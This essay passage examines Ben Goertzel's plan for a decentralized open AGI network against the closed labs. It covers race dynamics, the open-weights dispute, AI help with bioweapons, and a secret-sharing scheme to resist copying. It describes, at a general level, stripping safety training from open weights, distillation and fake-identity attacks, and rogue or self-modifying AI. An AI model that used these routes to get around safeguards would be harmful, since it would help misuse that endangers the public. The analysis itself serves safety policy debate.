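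This forecast weakens his reply to the closed laboratories. He says their lead doesn't matter much because rivals catch up within months, but on his own timetable a few months could be most of the takeoff. If efficiency rises 100-fold at a constant rate over six months, a group three months ahead would get 10 times as much from the same hardware as the group behind it. If the rise takes a year, the same lead would still give about a threefold advantage.

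People also can't follow the improvements of every system. Hyperon's developers might read each change to their own AGI while a rival's AGI improved where they couldn't see it. Goertzel told Shapira that he fears an arms race in which Trump's AI and Xi Jinping's AI each has to modify itself faster than the other. Independent groups competing on open code could feel the same pressure.

Goertzel is closer to Amodei on self-improvement than his tone suggests, since neither wants it to run at full speed. Amodei would limit it by law, while Goertzel would rely on the AGI's own caution and on a network that attracts more participants than its reckless competitors.

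### National leadership and the July letter

Goertzel thinks OpenAI has picked a side in an arms race. He is proud to be American but thinks no country is big enough to contain AGI. He warns that a model's loyalty to its developer or to a country doesn't make it good for humanity. The customer might be the US Department of Defense, whose secretary has promised to go on offense as well as defense.

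Goertzel is right that OpenAI's proposed evaluator is weak, since it can't stop a release. But his description of the plan as racing defensively omits that OpenAI says democratic governments should decide the pace of AI and supports international work on shared measurements. He also objects that anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its preference for defense. However, OpenAI mainly proposes that governments invest in protection against diseases and cyberattacks, no matter whose model causes them.

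The closed laboratories also disagree with one another. They had a dispute in July 2026, just after Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K3, which approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation.

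On 24 July a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open weights. Microsoft's copy lists OpenAI and Google among the signers, along with Meta, Nvidia and many smaller companies. The signers accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that open weights let more people find and fix a model's flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

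Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement three days later, Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, perhaps in secret for its army. He says a ban on publicly available models would do nothing to prevent that, and a ban on their use by American businesses wouldn't stop terrorists.

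He asks instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts the signers' claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants tests to settle the question.

Forlini points out that everyone in the dispute had a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people need to run open models, and companies that build products on other developers' models want those models to be cheap. Amodei's measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

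OpenAI thus keeps its best models closed while defending other developers' right to publish theirs, and Anthropic opposes a ban without sharing the signers' confidence in openness. Both companies want stronger export controls. Although they disagree about weights, both still assume that AI depends on scarce chips, an assumption Goertzel hopes to overturn.

### Shapira's objections to speeding up

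Goertzel is impatient for moral reasons. In 2010 he wrote that people who avoid building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure the diseases of old age. He told Shapira that he favors acceleration only if developers do it right, and prefers decentralized and defensive acceleration to speed for its own sake.

Goertzel's reason for doubling everyone's speed is that his group would win anyway, but this overlooks the size of the lead. If his group were 24 months from AGI and its nearest rival 36, doubling everyone's speed would cut those times to 12 and 18 months. His group would still win, but its lead would shrink from 12 months to 6, about as long as he expects the takeoff to last.

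Shapira also asked how dangerous the world would be without AGI. He suggested that if a catastrophe by 2100 were about 80% likely, even a risky AGI might be worth trying as a last resort, but that at 10% people should be more careful. Goertzel replied that nuclear and biological weapons make the danger real but that nobody can put a sensible number on it. Asked for his own probability of doom from AI, he answered "π percent".

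The case for speed depends heavily on how likely the other dangers are. Suppose AGI would end them all as soon as it arrived, and that it is delayed by two years, the most that Amodei mentions. If the other dangers add up to a 10% risk by 2100, spread evenly over the years, the delay adds about 0.3 percentage points of risk, and it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. If they add up to 80%, the delay has to reduce the risk from AI by more than 4 points. Goertzel's example of his grandmother raises both thresholds, because about 60 million people die every year and AGI might save some of them. But someone who won't estimate any of these risks can't be confident that building AGI faster is safer.

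Shapira's other main objection was that he couldn't see how power would balance if many groups had superhuman AI. One of them might try to conquer the rest, and since they all share one world, one AI's success can mean another's defeat. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He expects superintelligences to form a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, because agents that share ideas can solve more problems than agents that hide them.

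Even if Goertzel is right about superintelligences, the mindplex may come too late. He thinks an AI is more likely to go rogue before superintelligence arrives. He also conceded that a mindplex could be malevolent. He has a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself, but he has not managed to convince himself that a nasty one would become kind.

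Much therefore depends on giving the first AGI good values. Shapira thinks this is hard. Goertzel compared it to raising children, and said his three adult children had turned out pretty nice. Shapira replied that it is hard to know how much of their compassion was innate. Goertzel agreed that children are born with the capacity for compassion, and said developers would have to design the same capacity into an AGI before they could raise it well.

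## Misuse, copying and the limits of open weights

Even if developers give an open-source AGI good values, other people can copy it and change those values. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists might fork an open AGI project and make something terribly destructive. But they argued that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it. In their view, people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into working technology.

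They admitted that they couldn't estimate how strong this effect was. One historical case gives it some support. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. However, the argument assumes that people can't download skill, and an AI that plans the work and corrects mistakes might supply it.

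### Does AI supply the missing skill?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to complete tasks that model the making of a virus. Of these participants, 77 could use leading AI models and the web, and 76 could use only the web. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

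Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) without it, so AI made no significant difference to the main result. But it did help people get further, as the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching.

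So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. They also provided the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain.

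The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. In that respect, the participants were much like someone running an open model at home. But the models dated from mid-2025.

Anthropic is more worried about its newer models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 crosses this threshold, so as a precaution it treats the model as if it does. It made the same choice for Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026). It judges that neither model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

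In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, which suggests that skill still matters. But in a separate exercise, five biologists worked with AI specialists on plans to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of the other biologists. AI may therefore close the gap between specialists and non-specialists sooner in planning than in laboratory work.

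People who misuse AI may also be experts already. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The 2012 reply doesn't cover such experts. It would also fail if an AGI could do all the intellectual work itself, leaving only the manual work as a barrier.

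### Why he rejects plain open weights

Goertzel no longer relies on attackers being unskilled. He writes that "naive open weights are trivially forkable". Anyone can download the weights, train away the model's safety conditioning and run the result on their own machines, where nobody else can see what it does.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts published in February 2026, gives a similar assessment. It recognizes that open weights are valuable for research and for people with few resources. But developers can't recall the weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a closed model, and misuse is harder to prevent or trace.

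A closed developer can change a model's safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company reduced an earlier Fable model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. If that proved a mistake, Anthropic could restore the blocks for every user at once, whereas Moonshot AI can't change the safeguards in copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

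Safeguards matter more as models improve. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for its June models, Anthropic says it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If a model of similar ability had open weights, anyone could get a version without safeguards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If the same lag applies to dangerous abilities, open models would have matched Mythos 5 in them around October 2026. The lag may be longer for these abilities, since a developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

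Many open models pose no such danger. Mozilla describes one that East African farmers use to diagnose diseased cassava leaves and that is small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Goertzel's objection applies only to models capable enough to help cause a catastrophe.

### Would the network stay ahead of its copies?

Goertzel's alternative is a network that is worth more than any copy of it. A breakaway group could take Hyperon's public code, but it would lose the shared, constantly updated knowledge, the market of cooperating AI agents and the participants' reputations. He calls this advantage a "soft moat" and expects it to grow, because more participants would improve the network faster.

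Whether the network's lead over a fork grows depends on how fast each improves. Suppose the two start out equal, and the network doubles its ability every six months while the fork doubles its ability every year. After two years the network has improved 16-fold and the fork 4-fold, so the network is four times as capable and its lead is still growing. If both double every six months, they stay level.

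Openness makes it harder to keep a lead. If the network publishes all its improvements and the fork copies them every six months, the network in this example can never be more than twice as capable as the fork. Linux companies regularly take improvements from the main project. To stay further ahead, the network needs something a fork can't copy, such as live cooperation between its members or a secret component.

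No network like Goertzel's exists to test this on. The nearest evidence is the gap between closed and open models, which Mozilla finds "resets every release cycle" as closed models pull ahead and open ones then catch up. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The leaders have stayed ahead, but having more money and users has not widened their lead. This is weak evidence about Hyperon, because open models are mostly separate projects, not copies of the closed ones.

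Even a growing lead over forks might not prevent misuse. Goertzel himself imagines that an AGI one-tenth as intelligent as the global network might be enough for a terrorist group to build a devastating biological weapon. Suppose the network scores 100 for intelligence and an AGI becomes dangerous at 10. A fork that scores 5 and doubles in a year becomes dangerous, even if the network has risen to 400 in that time and doubled its relative lead.

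The result then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Goertzel thinks this varies with how fast the harm spreads, whether people can detect it early, and whether they have a remedy. Defenders can repair a hacked computer, but they can't recall a released virus. An attacker also needs only a brief advantage in one field, while defenders have to watch every field.

### Cryptographic laterality

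Goertzel worked out his main answer to copying, which he calls cryptographic laterality, soon after writing his reply to Anthropic and OpenAI. The aim is to spread the network's most valuable capability over many machines so that no one can steal it.

That skill is inference control, which means choosing the next step of reasoning. At any moment a logic engine could take a huge number of valid steps, and most of them lead nowhere useful. If Hyperon were looking for the cause of a fever, for example, it could ask about recent travel or work out the patient's age in days. The scheme works as follows:

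1. Hyperon reasons slowly and records which choices led to useful results.
2. It extracts patterns from these records and uses them to choose better steps next time. Patterns from biology, finance and other fields combine into general rules, which he expects to be more powerful than the rules from any one field.
3. The network keeps the most valuable rules, and the sensitive records behind them, only as secret shares on many machines.
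4. When Hyperon needs a difficult decision, enough of these machines compute it together. They reveal only the next action, such as requesting a premise, giving a source less weight or refusing the task.
5. At no point does any machine assemble the full set of rules.

The number and kind of machines would depend on the task. A simple question might need none of this protection. A risky question about biology and chemistry might need trusted machines from both fields, independent validators and a governance group. Goertzel also wants the reasoning itself to depend on knowledge held by many participants, because a log could list 50 machines even if one of them did all the important work.

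Secret sharing is an established technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, like the hours on a clock. To hide the number 7, someone chooses a random slope, here 2, and draws the line 7 + 2x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Three machines receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 0 and 2.

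Any two machines can recover the secret. The value changes from 9 at machine 1 to 0 at machine 2, a change of −9, which equals 2 modulo 11. One step back from machine 1 gives the secret, 9 − 2 = 7. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one slope that would produce that share.

Goertzel's scheme also has to compute with secrets without recovering them. Addition shows how this is possible. Suppose the same machines hold shares of a second secret, 3, from the line 3 + 4x:

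| Machine | Share of 7 | Share of 3 | Sum of its shares, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Each machine adds its own two shares. The sums lie on the line 10 + 6x, so any two machines can combine their sums to get 10, the correct total, without revealing that the original numbers were 7 and 3. Multiplication is harder because the machines have to exchange messages, which can make a long calculation over the internet slow. Goertzel would therefore do most of the reasoning without this protection and use it only for the small part that makes the most valuable choices.

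He expresses the goal as a limit on what an attacker can extract. Let F(B, T) be the greatest dangerous capability that someone with budget B and time T can assemble outside the network from anything they steal, copy or imitate. Let θ be the capability level at which a separate system could help cause a catastrophe. The scheme succeeds if F(B, T) < θ, even though the network as a whole is far above θ.

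This target is clear but hard to measure. Anthropic can't say with confidence whether its own models cross CB-1, and θ would be at least as hard to locate. F also rises over time, because attackers can combine what they steal with whatever public models exist. Even if the network leaked no more next year than this year, it could miss its target because open models had improved.

### Getting around the protection

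Goertzel calls distillation "the real remaining attack" on the scheme, since someone who can't steal the rules might still train a model to imitate the network's behavior. He would limit and monitor queries, and he hopes decisions will depend on so much changing information that an imitation quickly goes out of date.

Recent accusations against Chinese companies suggest that distillation is hard to stop. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Kimi K3 was out by late July, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot collected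 the data and trained on it in less than seven weeks. The agencies also say the companies spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection.

These are one government's accusations against foreign rivals. They also concern chatbots that give long answers, whereas Goertzel's control layer would reveal only brief decisions. But customers would still see the network's finished answers, and an attacker could train a model on those to gain some of the same abilities without learning how the network chose its steps. An imitation a month out of date might be good enough to help someone build a biological weapon.

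Fake identities are another weakness. If a decision needs seven of ten machines, a person who secretly runs seven under different names can authorize it alone. Goertzel wants a strong system of identity and reputation to prevent this, but a patient attacker can earn a reputation, as the xz attacker did. Raising the threshold makes theft harder but also makes sabotage easier, because fewer machines are needed to block a decision by refusing to take part. Any four can block it when the threshold is seven out of ten, and any two when it is nine.

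The cryptography also doesn't stop legitimate members from misusing the network together. If enough of them approve a harmful request, the machines will compute the answer. Goertzel therefore wants the network to screen tasks, limit their rate and refuse some of them. Closed laboratories control their users in similar ways, but he wants the rules set by many owners rather than one company.

He also concedes that protection will be weak at first, because the network won't yet have built up enough secret rules and records to make a copy much worse than the original. An early copy would also be less capable, but its owners could keep improving it. A single careless debugging log could expose the protected rules. Goertzel would use unprotected computing for most of the pattern-finding, which could also expose them unless his team keeps the most valuable patterns out of it.

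In his earlier post, Goertzel accepts that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantage outside it, and that no design makes engineered pathogens easy to handle. Cryptographic laterality also protects only his own network, so it cannot make Kimi K3 or any other published model less dangerous.

### A secret part in an open system

Goertzel says Hyperon is safer than a transformer because people can read its reasoning. But cryptographic laterality hides the rules that choose one chain of inference over the alternatives, so people could read only the finished chains.

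A chain of valid reasoning steps can still mislead if the choice of steps is one-sided. Suppose Hyperon recommends a drug and correctly shows that it treats the patient's infection. If the hidden rules don't include a check for side effects, the advice may be dangerous even though nothing in the chain is false. The gap would be harder to notice in a longer chain.

Inspectors could test the hidden rules on many cases and look for patterns like this. But then they would be inferring the system's aims from its behavior, which is Goertzel's complaint about transformers. They might have less information than a closed company's own researchers, who can examine all of a model's weights.

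Goertzel includes an audit layer with records of who approved each decision, human review, and cryptographic proofs that disclose selected facts. The proofs could show that the machines had followed the agreed rules and that nobody had secretly replaced them. That would be an advantage over a company whose customers have to take its word for this. But the proofs couldn't show that the rules were good, because the network learns them from experience and nobody would have read them in full.

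The secrecy that stops a terrorist from taking a full-strength copy of Goertzel's network also stops honest dissenters, which weakens an important protection for members of an open project. If Linux's leaders started abusing their position, other developers could take everything and continue without them. Members of Goertzel's network who thought that rich token holders had captured it could leave with the public code, but without the network's most valuable skill.

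The network could let a large enough group of members reconstruct the rules to inspect them or to carry out a justified split. But any group that can reconstruct the rules can also copy them.
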